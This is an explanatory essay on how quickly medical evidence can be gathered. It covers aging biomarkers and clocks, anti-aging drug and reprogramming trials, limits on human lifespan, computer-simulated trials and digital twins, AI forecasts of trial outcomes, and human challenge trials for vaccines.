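Waziry and colleagues later analyzed stored blood from 197 of them. The diet group aged 2–3% more slowly as measured by DunedinPACE, and aging tended to slow more in people who cut more calories. PhenoAge and GrimAge showed no difference between the groups. An earlier summary by Waziry (2022), *DOES CALORIC RESTRICTION SLOW THE PROCESS OF BIOLOGICAL AGING?*, covered six measures. Some of the other clocks shifted slightly toward faster aging, but chance could explain those shifts.

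In a different analysis of the same trial, *Epigenome-wide Association Study Analysis of Calorie Restriction in Humans, CALERIETM Trial Analysis* found that dieting changed methylation in a healthy direction at sites linked to smoking and body weight, but moved it toward older age at sites linked to calendar age.

Researchers cannot tell whether DunedinPACE, the one clock that moved, was the most sensitive or simply wrong, because nobody knows the right answer. It may have detected a change in the pace of aging that the other clocks would take longer to register, since two years at a slightly slower pace would barely change a person's accumulated age. The diet also improved participants' blood chemistry and the health of their hearts and metabolism, which fits a real benefit.

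Waziry and colleagues suggest that the slower pace could correspond to a 10–15% lower risk of death, based on studies that followed people with different DunedinPACE readings. Gompertz's law gives a much smaller reduction for the diet alone. Two years at a pace 2–3% slower would leave someone two or three weeks younger than they would otherwise be, and lower their death rate by about 0.4%. A 10% reduction would take at least 40 years at the slower pace. People with naturally slow readings may have had them for decades, or may be healthier for other reasons. CALERIE's data can't show which estimate is right, because follow-up ended with the diet, and detecting a 10–15% reduction takes between 1,600 and 3,800 deaths.

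A much larger comparison appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Raghav Sehgal and his colleagues calculated 16 clocks for each of 51 earlier studies of possible aging treatments, according to Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data*. Nexithon Technologies' *51 Trials, 16 Aging Clocks, and the $101M Measurement Gap* (2026) reports that the clocks fitted to mortality responded fairly consistently and agreed with one another, while those fitted to calendar age mostly did not. Gastric bypass surgery improved a metabolic score but did not change any of the general clocks, even though long-term studies have linked weight-loss surgery to fewer deaths.

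This is progress because it narrows the choice of clocks. But agreement between clocks is weaker evidence than it seems, since clocks fitted to similar outcomes can share the same faults. In *Comparing the Responsiveness of Epigenetic Aging Biomarkers*, Sehgal says that if the measures are eventually validated, he expects researchers to identify effective treatments in a few years or even months.

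### A biomarker that cannot be gamed

Amodei guesses that the most important thing needed to double the human lifespan may be "reliable, non-Goodhart-able biomarkers of human aging". The phrase refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. With such a biomarker, developers could test a treatment, improve it and test it again within months.

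Powerful AI would worsen the problem Amodei describes because it could search through so many treatments. Suppose it tests 10,000, of which ten slow aging. The clock responds to all ten, but also to 1% of the useless ones. The AI then has about 110 apparent successes, and only 9% of them are real. If it then adjusts the molecules to improve the clock reading as much as possible, it may favor those that change blood DNA most directly.

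A drug could improve the measurements used to design it without improving health. Developers could reduce this risk by judging the drug on other measurements, such as grip strength, memory, kidney function and resistance to infection, because it is harder to improve all of these without making people healthier. Researchers would still eventually have to compare aging-clock readings with deaths. A treatment that reversed aging by eight years would be ideal for this comparison, because a one-year trial could test both the treatment and the clocks. If the best available treatments only slow aging, the first comparison will take several years.

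### The trials under way

The most famous proposed trial, Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME), has not started. Nir Barzilai, who directs the aging research institute at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, planned it with the American Federation for Aging Research. The trial would follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 at 14 institutions for six years. The researchers would count new cases of diseases such as cancer, heart disease and dementia as well as deaths, because waiting for deaths alone would take longer.

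Barzilai has been promoting the trial for almost a decade. In September 2026 he told the Israeli newspaper Globes that it had been delayed because it lacked money and the FDA had not recognized aging as a disease. Metformin is a cheap generic, so no company has much reason to pay for a large trial of it. Barzilai now plans to compare other drugs with each other instead. He considers the indirect evidence for metformin sufficient, including findings that diabetics who take it outlive people without diabetes. That evidence is doubtful, because Keys and colleagues (2022) looked for the same advantage in Danish records and did not find it.

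Even with enough money, TAME might have missed a drug that slowed aging. If 5% of the participants had a first disease or died each year, the trial could reliably detect a reduction of about a fifth in these events. If the events, like deaths, become twice as common with every eight years of age, a drug that stopped aging would reduce them by 24% over the six years, which the trial would probably detect. A drug that halved the speed of aging would reduce them by 13%, and the trial would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting that. TAME was therefore better suited to drugs that also prevent particular diseases directly.

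A smaller trial, VITAL-H, led from San Antonio, will give 726 people in their 60s rapamycin, the weight-loss drug semaglutide, the diabetes drug dapagliflozin or a placebo, and follow them for three years. The US government's health research agency ARPA-H will provide up to $38 million, according to Texas Public Radio's *San Antonio's Barshop Institute to test three approved drugs for slowing aging* (2026). The main results will be biological markers and tests of mobility, thinking, senses and vitality. With about 180 people per group, the trial will record too few deaths to show an effect on survival, but it may show whether a drug helps people stay strong and alert.

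ARPA-H has also given Barzilai $8 million to combine existing tests into one reliable panel. He has taken about 12 biological-age tests himself and told Globes that eight of them roughly agreed.

The first clinical trial of partial cell reprogramming, which aims to make old cells younger, is under way in the eye. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. A fully reprogrammed cell loses its specialized identity and can become cancerous. Partial reprogramming switches on some of these genes for a limited time, in the hope that the cell will keep that identity.

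Life Biosciences (2026) announced in June that the first patient had received ER-100, which uses three of the four genes. Doctors inject a harmless virus carrying the genes into one eye, and the patient then takes antibiotics for several weeks to switch the genes on, as NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality* explains. The company left out the fourth gene, c-MYC, because of its links to cancer, and chose the eye partly because any harm is likely to stay there, according to Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*. The trial will include about 18 people with glaucoma or another optic nerve disease. It mainly tests safety but also measures vision.

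If ER-100 restores lost sight, doctors could know within months, since damage to the optic nerve is normally permanent. Restored sight would strongly support reprogramming in one tissue, but it would reveal little about reprogramming a whole body, where even a rare cancer-causing cell could be fatal. If none of the trial's 18 participants suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as about one in six, by the rule of three. Contrary Research's *the anti aging therapeutics boom* (2026) says the trial will last five years. In late November, Griffin's *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean* (2026) still described the underlying theory as unproven in people.

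### Could people live to 150?

The strongest case against radical life extension comes from population records. *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (Olshansky et al., 2024) studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. Life expectancy was still rising overall, but more slowly than before. The paper concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can markedly slow aging.

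Gompertz's law, that an adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years, helps explain why gains in life expectancy become harder. Halving the death rate at every adult age adds only about eight years of life, because people then reach each level of risk eight years later. Eliminating a disease that causes a fifth of deaths at every age adds less than three. To raise life expectancy from 80 to 150 this way, medicine would have to cut death rates by a factor of more than 400. Defeating cancer and heart disease, as Amodei predicts, would therefore not bring the 150-year lifespan he also predicts much closer.

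Some researchers also argue that human lifespan has a limit. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died at 122. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings*, a 2022 review, cites an estimate that even under ideal conditions the body would lose the ability to sustain itself between the ages of 120 and 150.

In *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, the oncologist Blagosklonny (2021) replied that such limits describe people who have never had an effective aging treatment. He pointed out that drugs and genetic changes that postpone age-related diseases in animals also raise their maximum lifespan. This is a fair answer to arguments based on past trends, and Olshansky and colleagues allow for it by making an exception for slower aging. But it shows only that the limit might move, and the gains in mice fall far short of doubling lifespan.

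Those who expect escape velocity think early treatments only need to keep people alive until better ones arrive. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) describes a radio debate in which David Sinclair suggested that medicine could extend life only modestly, perhaps by 30%. The bioethicist Leon Kass answered that modest successes often lead to much larger ones, and de Grey agreed with Kass. In the earlier example, a 70-year-old who became eight years younger would have eight years before returning to the original level of risk, which is long enough for a one-year trial of the next treatment and perhaps for several.

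Verification would thus be fast enough for escape velocity, provided that each treatment reverses aging rather than slowing it. But it is doubtful whether the successes would continue, because each treatment would have to repair damage that the previous ones had missed, in every organ that could kill the patient. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, a 2025 essay whose authors include a specialist in cancer cell biology, doubts that this is feasible because the body's systems are so closely connected that changing one is likely to harm others. No experiment has yet shown whether it is feasible, even in mice.

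No one alive today is known to have reached 120, so nobody can turn 150 for at least 30 years. If Amodei's doubling of lifespan happened on schedule, we would have to infer it from a death rate that had stopped rising or fallen sharply, by calculating how long people would live if it stayed that way.

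## Can computer simulation replace trials in people?

Researchers would not have to wait for deaths if a computer could calculate who would die with a treatment and who would die without it. Some AI simulations of a trial take a month or less, according to a Reuters story published by KSL in October 2026. But companies use terms such as "virtual trial" and "digital twin" for several methods that differ in what they save.

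| Method | What it supplies | Who takes the new drug | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating a mechanism | Equations for how an organ or device works | Virtual patients | Virtual patients |
| Forecasting a trial | A prediction that the trial will succeed or fail | Nobody, until the real trial | None |
| Digital twins | A forecast of how each participant would fare without the drug | Real patients | Randomized patients, often fewer |
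| External control arm | Data on untreated patients from records or earlier trials | Real patients | People outside the trial |

### The diabetes simulator

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. An artificial pancreas delivers it through a pump, and an algorithm sets the dose from a glucose sensor's readings. In 2008 the FDA allowed developers to test these algorithms on a simulator, built at the universities of Virginia and Padova, instead of on animals.

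The simulator treats the body as a few connected compartments. Its equations calculate how fast glucose from a meal passes through the stomach and gut into the blood, and how insulin then removes it. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) describes how the simulator also imitates the errors of particular glucose sensors and the delivery of insulin by particular pumps. Its 300 virtual patients differ in characteristics such as weight and daily insulin dose, chosen to cover the range among real adults, adolescents and children. *Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field, reports that simulating 24 hours takes less than two seconds.

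The University of Virginia said at the time that skipping animal tests had cut development from several years to six months. According to *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, nobody has used animal experiments to design these algorithms since then. Developers still had to run trials in people, and those trials exposed a fault in the simulator. *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014) reports that low blood sugar was much more frequent in real patients than in virtual ones. The team then revised the model.

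### A breast-imaging trial without patients

In *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018) simulated an entire imaging trial at the FDA. They tested whether tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from many X-rays, finds tumors better than an ordinary mammogram. For the project, called VICTRE, they generated 2,986 virtual women, placed lesions in about two-thirds of them, and calculated how X-rays would pass through each breast. Thirty computer programs then read the images.

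The team compared the results with those of a human trial. Both trials measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tomosynthesis scored 0.043 higher than mammography in the human trial and 0.059 higher in VICTRE. The human trial took about four years, while the virtual trial took 1.75 years, including the design work, and used about a third of the resources. The main computation took two weeks, so a second trial with the same models could be much faster.

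The two trials gave different results for microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. Tomosynthesis was better at finding them in VICTRE but slightly worse in the human trial, and chance does not easily explain a gap this large. One possible reason is that virtual women do not move during the scan. The virtual readers also had an easier task, because they knew the lesion's shape and where to look for it.

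VICTRE replicated a finished trial, so it did not replace one. It tested only whether readers could detect a lesion, not whether women benefited. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* notes that a trial with more than 100,000 participants is still comparing the two methods.

Both projects addressed narrow questions about well-understood processes. Physicists know how X-rays pass through tissue, and diabetes researchers had measured how meals and insulin change blood sugar. Researchers could also check the answers within hours or days. Simulating a drug's effects on a poorly understood disease over five years has none of these advantages.

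### Simulating what a drug does

Some drug effects are simple enough to simulate. To predict whether a drug will cause a dangerous heart rhythm, researchers measure how strongly it blocks the channels that carry electric current through heart cells. In the simplest version, the share of channels left open is

share open = 1 / (1 + C/IC₅₀)

where C is the drug's concentration and IC₅₀ is the concentration that blocks half the channels. A model of a heart cell then calculates how the heartbeat changes. Regulators have endorsed a method of this kind, according to Balmus, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a review of the field.

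It is usually harder to simulate whether a drug works. The review describes a model of chronic hepatitis B that researchers fitted to data from 386 patients and used to simulate a trial of 32,000 virtual patients. The simulation correctly showed that patients with less viral protein in their blood respond better to treatment, but it got the size of the response wrong. Adding more virtual patients can't correct such an error, because they contain no information beyond the model and the data from the original 386 people.

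In a bolder attempt, researchers simulated 204,691 patients with diseased arteries and predicted that inclisiran, the cholesterol drug sold as Leqvio, would cut heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 25.2% over five years. They made the prediction before any trial had reported whether inclisiran prevents these events, so trial results will be a real test of the simulation. The test is relatively easy, though, because many trials of other drugs have already measured how much lowering LDL cholesterol helps.

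Regulators expect more evidence for a model when more depends on it. Under M15, an international guideline adopted in January 2026, a company must state the question, the model's role in answering it, and the consequences if the model is wrong. The FDA proposed a similar approach for AI models in January 2025. A simulation that helps choose a dose may need only modest support, but one that replaces a trial would face the strictest scrutiny because it departs so far from normal practice. Balmus and colleagues found no dedicated approval route for simulated drug trials.

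### Digital twins in a real trial

In engineering, a digital twin is a model of one particular machine that engineers keep updating with new measurements. Balmus and colleagues know of no published simulated trial that used such a model of a patient. In drug trials, the term usually means something simpler, a forecast of how one participant would fare without the new drug. Unlearn (2025), a company that makes these forecasts, asks in a set of slides why researchers treat each trial as if it were the first in its disease when control groups in different trials are so similar.

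Its method, called PROCOVA, works as follows:

1. Researchers train a model on control patients from earlier studies and then stop changing it.
2. The model forecasts each new participant's outcome on placebo, using only measurements from before treatment.
3. Chance decides who receives the drug, as in any randomized trial.
4. Statisticians estimate the drug's effect after adjusting for the forecasts.

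The adjustment helps because patients differ for reasons unrelated to the drug. If the forecasts have a correlation of r with the actual outcomes, they explain a share r² of the variation. The number of patients needed is proportional to the variation that remains:

patients needed = patients needed without forecasts × (1 − r²)

If the forecasts of patients' outcomes have a correlation of 0.3 with the actual outcomes, a trial needs 9% fewer patients. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by 25%, and 0.7 reduces it by 49%. A bad forecast doesn't reduce the number, but it won't make a useless drug look effective, because randomization keeps the treatment and control groups comparable.

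Simpler adjustments provide much of the same gain. Kahan, Jairath and colleagues (2014), in *The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials*, examined 12 outcomes from eight studies and adjusted for ordinary factors known to predict those outcomes. In trials designed for 80% power, this raised median power to 92.6%, about as much as recruiting 50% more patients would. If ordinary factors already give a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and a digital twin raises it to 0.6, the twin reduces the number of patients needed by only a further 15%.

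In September 2022 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)*. *Covariate Adjustment* (Brandt, 2023) explains that the opinion covers trials with continuous outcomes, such as scores on a memory test, and that companies should justify using the method instead of a simpler adjustment. The EMA accepted the statistical method, a version of an old one, but did not assess how to build the forecasting model, so it did not endorse any particular AI. The FDA's 2023 guidance also allows such forecasts if researchers fix them before they learn who received the drug, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development*.

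Unlearn says its method can shrink control groups by up to 35%, but independent evidence points to smaller reductions. *How to improve statistical power in a trial with SCA2 patients* tested similar methods on a 45-patient trial in a rare brain disease and found that the best one would have let the trial enroll six fewer patients. Later Alzheimer's studies have mostly revisited completed trials. *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology* (Wang, Florian and colleagues, 2025) applied digital twins to AbbVie's 453-patient trial of tilavonemab, and *Leveraging digital twins for sample size reduction, powering secondary endpoints or subgroups* (Kusiak, Mak‐McCully and colleagues, 2025) simulated the donanemab trial.

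Using digital twins to enroll fewer patients shortens recruitment but not the time each patient must spend in the trial. Enrollment took about three and a half of the A4 Alzheimer's trial's eight years. A 25% smaller trial might have finished enrolling about ten months sooner, but its last participant would still have needed 240 weeks of treatment. If the drug's effect grew steadily, the researchers could instead have enrolled the full number of participants and treated each for about 13% less time.

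Covariate adjustment also reduces trial size least in prevention trials, where a reduction would help most. *More efficient and inclusive time-to-event trials with covariate adjustment* found that adjustment shrinks event-driven trials most when many participants have the event. If only 2% of people have a heart attack each year, even a good forecast leaves it mostly uncertain who will have one.

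### Borrowing a control group

An external control arm goes further and eliminates the randomized control group. Unlearn's slides quote Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug center, asking supporters of placebo trials "would you be willing to die to give a p-value?" If researchers already knew exactly how untreated patients fare, a trial would need only a quarter as many new participants, because it would not have to recruit a control group or account for chance variation in that group's results.

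Comparable patients are hard to find. People who join trials are often healthier than those who don't, and general care may have improved since the earlier patients fell ill. Doctors may also have measured the disease differently. Researchers can also bias the comparison if they start counting time at the first dose for treated patients but at diagnosis for untreated ones, because the treated patients have already survived long enough to start the drug. Statisticians can match the groups only on recorded characteristics, such as age.

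Sacks, Chalmers and Smith (1982) compared trials of the same six treatments. The new treatment looked better in 79% of trials that used past patients as controls, but in only 20% of randomized trials. Adding more patients to a trial with past controls would not remove this bias, because a larger sample reduces only chance error.

Regulators accept external controls when the disease is predictable and the effect is large. In 2017 the FDA approved Brineura for a form of Batten disease, which destroys children's ability to walk and talk. Its maker had compared 22 treated children with 42 untreated children from earlier records. Untreated children reliably lose these abilities within a few years, so the difference between the groups was convincing.

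Huntington's disease varies more from person to person. In September 2025, the company uniQure reported that 12 people who received a high dose of its gene therapy had declined 75% more slowly over three years than similar untreated people outside the trial. In November, the company said the FDA no longer considered this comparison adequate for an application. The treatment requires brain surgery, and people willing and fit enough to have it may differ from other patients in ways that matching doesn't account for. The FDA had warned in draft guidance in 2023 that external control groups are unlikely to provide credible proof in many situations.

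Control groups can differ even between trials of the same drug. Biogen (2026) announced in December that litifilimab had failed in two large trials in systemic lupus, an immune disease that can affect many organs. It reported that patients on placebo had improved more in these trials than placebo patients had in its earlier, smaller trial. If Biogen had reused the earlier placebo patients as its control group, the drug would have looked better than it did.

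### Can AI predict which trials will fail?

An AI system had predicted litifilimab's failure. In July 2026 BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, gave Reuters forecasts for several prominent trials before anyone knew their results. Its software simulates patients who match a trial's entry rules and tests a model of the drug on them. KSL reports that five of the six forecasts that could be checked by October were right.

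| Treatment | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran for muscular dystrophy | No significant benefit | Correct |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | Success | Correct |
| Wainua for heart disease | Weak benefit | Correct |
| Ziltivekimab for heart disease | Failure in its first trial | Correct |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Correct |
| Pelacarsen for heart disease | Success | Wrong |
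| Litifilimab for systemic lupus | Failure | Correct (December) |
| Zasocitinib for Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis | Failure | Apparently not reported by early December |

Coin flips would get at least five of six right 11% of the time, and at least six of seven 6% of the time. A person who knew the field would do better. BioSpace's *Biogen’s lupus bet offers mixed results* quotes analysts who call systemic lupus "historically" a very tough disease for drug developers. Biogen's Diana Gallagher had warned in October that an AI relying on past results could be prone to predicting failure in lupus. If the strong placebo response caused the failure, a model of the drug's biology may have predicted the right outcome for the wrong reason.

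The del-desiran forecast is more impressive because investors had expected a better result. Novartis's chief executive had predicted annual sales of $5 billion, and the company's shares fell 11% when the trial failed. But seven forecasts are too few to show how reliable the system is.

After the pelacarsen error, co-founder Bragi Lovetrue said the company had "got the mechanism wrong" by ignoring inherited differences in the size of the Lp(a) particle. That may be correct, but explanations are easy to find once the result is known. A forecast for olpasiran, published before its trial results come out in 2028, would be a better test.

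Insilico Medicine has tested a different system, inClinico, on many more trials. It trained inClinico on more than 55,600 Phase 2 trials and reported 79% accuracy on trials whose results came later, according to VentureBeat's *Insilico Medicine’s generative AI tool inClinico’s high accuracy*. By comparison, always predicting failure would be right about 71% of the time if Insilico's sample was typical, because about 71% of Phase 2 programs fail to advance.

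Even an imperfect forecasting system could be valuable if it identified both the drugs that would succeed and those that would fail. Suppose 100 drugs are ready for Phase 2, and 29 would succeed. A system that correctly identified 80% of each group would spare companies 57 failed trials but would also discard six drugs that work. Of the drugs it let through, 62% would succeed instead of 29%, though each would still need its full trial.

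Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the simulation company QuantHealth, expects that between 2027 and 2029 it will become unethical to enroll patients in a trial that will probably fail. Most Phase 2 trials already fail, but doctors run them because nobody knows which ones will. Beca's argument would apply only if forecasts became reliable enough to remove that doubt. BioinvestGPT predicts that one of Takeda's drugs will fail, but the company's research chief, Andy Plump, doesn't think AI is near making "definitive predictions".

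### Virtual cells

Some researchers hope to build a simulated patient, starting with models of individual cells. They train these AI models, called virtual cells, on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells, then use them to predict what happens when a gene is switched off or a drug is added.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested how well seven deep-learning models predict the effect of changing one or two genes on the activity of all the others. None did better than simple methods. For pairs of genes, the simplest method just added up the effects of changing each gene alone. Miller and colleagues (2025) replied that common scoring methods barely distinguish good predictions from poor ones, and that deep learning outperforms simple methods on better-designed measures. The dispute suggests that these models have learned something, but that researchers don't yet agree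 on how to measure it.

The data are growing quickly. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, trained its 2025 model, State, on about 170 million undisturbed cells and more than 100 million cells that had been treated with drugs or genetically altered. Most of the treated or altered cells came from cell lines grown in dishes. Even a perfect model of those cells would not show how a liver, an immune system and a brain respond together over several years.

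GSK's Phenformer learns to connect people's genomes with their traits and illnesses, according to Hindustan Times' *An AI revolution in drugmaking is under way* (January 2026). GSK uses it to suggest possible causes of disease, which researchers must then test.

### Could a far better AI simulate a patient?

An AI might be able to simulate patients without modeling every molecule in the body. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without calculating how each atom moves, and an AI might similarly learn the patterns that connect a drug to its effects from genomes, scans, medical records and the results of thousands of old trials. Together, these sources hold more data than any human team could read. UK Biobank alone has followed the health of about half a million people.

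A simulation would also only need to predict results accurately for groups of patients, not for every individual. If the model's uncertainty estimates were reliable, companies could keep their longest trials for drugs whose predicted effects were uncertain and use simulation for drugs similar to proven ones, such as another treatment that lowers LDL in the usual way. Each new trial would improve the model. Powerful AI could probably achieve much of this within a few years, because most of the data already exist.

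The objection is strongest for new kinds of treatment. Medical records show what happened to patients whose doctors chose their treatment, and the sickest patients often get the most treatment, so the records can make a good drug look harmful. Studies of inherited variants avoid that problem, but as with pelacarsen, they may not predict what happens when treatment starts late in a disease. Until someone had lowered Lp(a) for several years in people with diseased arteries, there were no data showing the effect of doing so, and even a more intelligent AI could not have extracted it from existing records.

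An AI could design studies to collect the missing data, and some of it would arrive quickly. A glucose sensor takes a reading every few minutes, so a few weeks with volunteers can produce enough data to test a model of how a new insulin works. But testing a model of how a new drug changes the risk of dementia over ten years would require some people to take that drug, or a very similar one, for ten years.

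## How much time does deliberately infecting volunteers save?

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers can wait months for participants to catch the disease. In a human challenge trial, they vaccinate volunteers and then infect them on purpose, so many of those without protection fall ill within days. A review counted 308 studies between 1980 and 2021 that exposed people to live germs, according to Gazeta's *As pessoas que se voluntariam para serem infectadas por doenças* (in Portuguese).

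### From the laboratory to the isolation ward

Researchers have to complete two steps before they can test a vaccine, and four more to test it:

1. They choose a strain of the germ and grow it to the manufacturing standards that apply to medicines.
2. They give unvaccinated volunteers a low dose and raise it until most become infected without getting seriously ill.
3. They randomly assign new volunteers to the vaccine or a comparison injection.
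4. Some weeks later, they expose everyone to the same dose.
5. They examine the volunteers every day, in isolation if the infection could spread.
6. They treat those who fall ill, and if necessary clear the germ from the others.

Trial procedures depend on the disease. In the British COVID-19 study, staff dripped the virus into volunteers' noses and quarantined them for at least 14 days. *Pre-existing and early cellular immune factors correlate with functionally complete protection* describes daily blood and lung-function tests and a chest scan on day 5. Typhoid spreads mainly through contaminated food and water, so volunteers in an Oxford trial could live at home and visit a clinic every day.

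Researchers can reuse a tested strain and dose in many later trials, but they need more preparation for a new germ or a new research center. Chin (2026), in *A Canadian first*, reports that researchers in Montreal and Halifax have begun infecting volunteers with influenza for the first time in Canada. They are still establishing the method, although researchers elsewhere have used it for decades.

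### 46 volunteers or 5,500

Suppose a vaccine is 70% effective. If 1% of unvaccinated people catch the disease in a season, 0.3% of vaccinated people will catch it. In a challenge trial that infects 60% of the unvaccinated volunteers, 18% of the vaccinated ones will become infected. With two equal groups and the same 90% power as before, the number of people needed is about

N = 21 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

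where p₁ is the share of unvaccinated people who become infected and p₂ the share of vaccinated people. The field trial needs about 5,500 people and the challenge trial 46.

Those numbers are only enough to show that the vaccine has some effect. Showing that it is more than 30% effective, as Pfizer had to do for its COVID vaccine, takes more people.

| Share of unvaccinated people infected | People needed to show any effect | People needed to show more than 30% efficacy |
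|---|---|---|
| 1% (field trial) | 5,500 | 12,600 |
| 30% (challenge, lower dose) | 140 | 360 |
| 60% (challenge, higher dose) | 46 | 150 |

A higher dose of the pathogen lets a trial use fewer volunteers, but it can overwhelm a vaccine that would protect people against the smaller doses they encounter in ordinary life.

Each volunteer typically spends about six weeks in such a trial, four between vaccination and exposure and two under observation afterward. The field trial lasts at least a season. *Antibody-Based Correlates of Protection against Cholera* notes that the number of cases is unpredictable and sometimes too low to show whether a vaccine works.

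### Typhoid: a low estimate that arrived early

*Efficacy and immunogenicity of a Vi-tetanus toxoid conjugate vaccine* (Jin, Gibani and colleagues, 2017) describes the Oxford typhoid trial. About a month after vaccination, volunteers drank typhoid bacteria, with bicarbonate to neutralize their stomach acid. Typhoid developed in 24 of the 31 people in the comparison group and 13 of the 37 who received the new vaccine, an efficacy of 54.6%. Advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended the vaccine in October 2017, and the challenge trial provided key evidence, according to *Controlled human infectious models, a path forward in uncovering immunological correlates*.

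The first field result came two years later. *Efficacy of Typhoid Conjugate Vaccine in Nepal* reports 7 cases among 10,005 vaccinated children and 38 among 10,014 other children after a year, for an efficacy of 81.6%. The Nepal trial needed 20,019 children to collect 45 cases, while the Oxford comparison produced 37 cases from 68 adults. *Typhoid Conjugate Vaccines* reports similar efficacy in the field in Malawi (80.7%) and Bangladesh (85%).

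The challenge trial probably underestimated the vaccine's efficacy because it used a large dose and counted infections too mild to show up in a field trial. When Jin and colleagues counted only people who had a fever followed by bacteria in the blood, the estimated efficacy rose to 87.1%. But they chose that definition after seeing the data, so the estimate's closeness to the field results is weaker evidence than it seems.

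Even this trial took longer than six weeks overall. Enrollment lasted more than 14 months because each volunteer had to pass medical screening and then visit the clinic daily.

### Cholera and malaria

The FDA licensed the cholera vaccine Vaxchora for American travelers in 2016, using a challenge trial as its evidence of efficacy. The agency's announcement, reproduced by Global & Disaster Medicine, says that researchers exposed 68 vaccinated volunteers and 66 who had received a placebo to cholera. The vaccine was 90% effective in people exposed ten days after vaccination and 80% in those exposed after three months. According to *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, these figures are for severe diarrhea, defined as more than three liters in a day.

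According to The Hospitalist, the FDA also said that nobody had established whether Vaxchora works in people who live where cholera is common. *Geographic disparities impacting oral vaccine performance* describes a large randomized trial in Jakarta that found no protection over four years from an earlier vaccine made from the same weakened strain, although the strain had done well in American challenge trials. Previous exposure may explain part of the difference, because only 42% of Jakarta participants who already had high antibody levels responded to the vaccine, compared with 86% of those with low levels.

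For malaria, challenge trials have mostly helped researchers decide which vaccines deserve a field trial. In 2017 Oxford's Jenner Institute tested the R21 vaccine on volunteers who each held an arm against a cup of five infected mosquitoes, A Gazeta reports. The WHO recommended R21 in 2023, after field trials in African children. Adrian Hill, who directs the institute, estimates that challenge studies have contributed to at least 12 vaccines in two decades.

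### Why the British COVID-19 study came after the vaccines

Planning for the British study began in early 2020 (Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues, *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*, 2026). In October the government promised £33.6 million and expected the study to start in January, with results by May 2021 (Parallel Parliament, 2020). A special committee then had to review the study's ethics (Health Research Authority, *Reviewing the world's first COVID-19 challenge study*, 2021). It approved the study in February, the week Britain met its target of offering 15 million people a first vaccine dose (Royal Free London).

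The first volunteer started on 6 March 2021, three months after Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine, and the last on 8 July. This was only the dose-finding step, and the team had not yet tested any vaccine. *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports that the team recruited 36 people aged 18 to 30 and left two out of the analysis because they had developed antibodies before exposure. Of the other 34, 18 became infected, and none fell seriously ill.

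Preparing the virus and getting approval therefore took longer than Pfizer's field trial. A challenge trial could have saved time only if researchers had prepared much faster. Suppose they had found a suitable dose of the virus by late July 2020, when Pfizer began the final stage of its trial. Volunteers could have received two vaccine doses by mid-August and the virus two weeks later, giving an answer by late September, about six weeks before Pfizer announced its first results.

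Vaccinating people six weeks earlier could have saved many lives. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that COVID vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, an average of 1.2 million a month. But a challenge trial would not have brought every dose forward by six weeks, because vaccine was scarce well into 2021. The safety data the FDA wanted were also not ready until late November 2020. An earlier efficacy result would have saved lives only if regulators had acted on less safety evidence or started with the people at greatest risk.

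### Is it right to infect healthy people?

Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith (2020) made the best-known argument for COVID-19 challenge trials in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*. They proposed recruiting healthy people aged 20 to 45 who lived where the virus was spreading. These volunteers could give informed consent, and might well have caught the virus anyway, without the close monitoring and prompt care that a trial provides. An earlier vaccine would also save lives in the wider population.

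The risk of death was small. Levin and colleagues (2020) estimated that COVID-19 killed about one in 10,000 infected people aged 25. At that rate, a trial that infected 100 volunteers would have about a 1% chance of causing a death, and screening out people with other illnesses would lower that chance.

The risk of lasting harm was harder to judge in 2020, and no treatment could reliably stop a severe case. The British team initially gave six volunteers the antiviral drug remdesivir as a precaution. It also followed participants for a year. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*, a small study, reports slightly lower cognitive test scores among those who had become infected, although none of them complained of lasting problems. Volunteers consenting in 2020 could not have known about this result.

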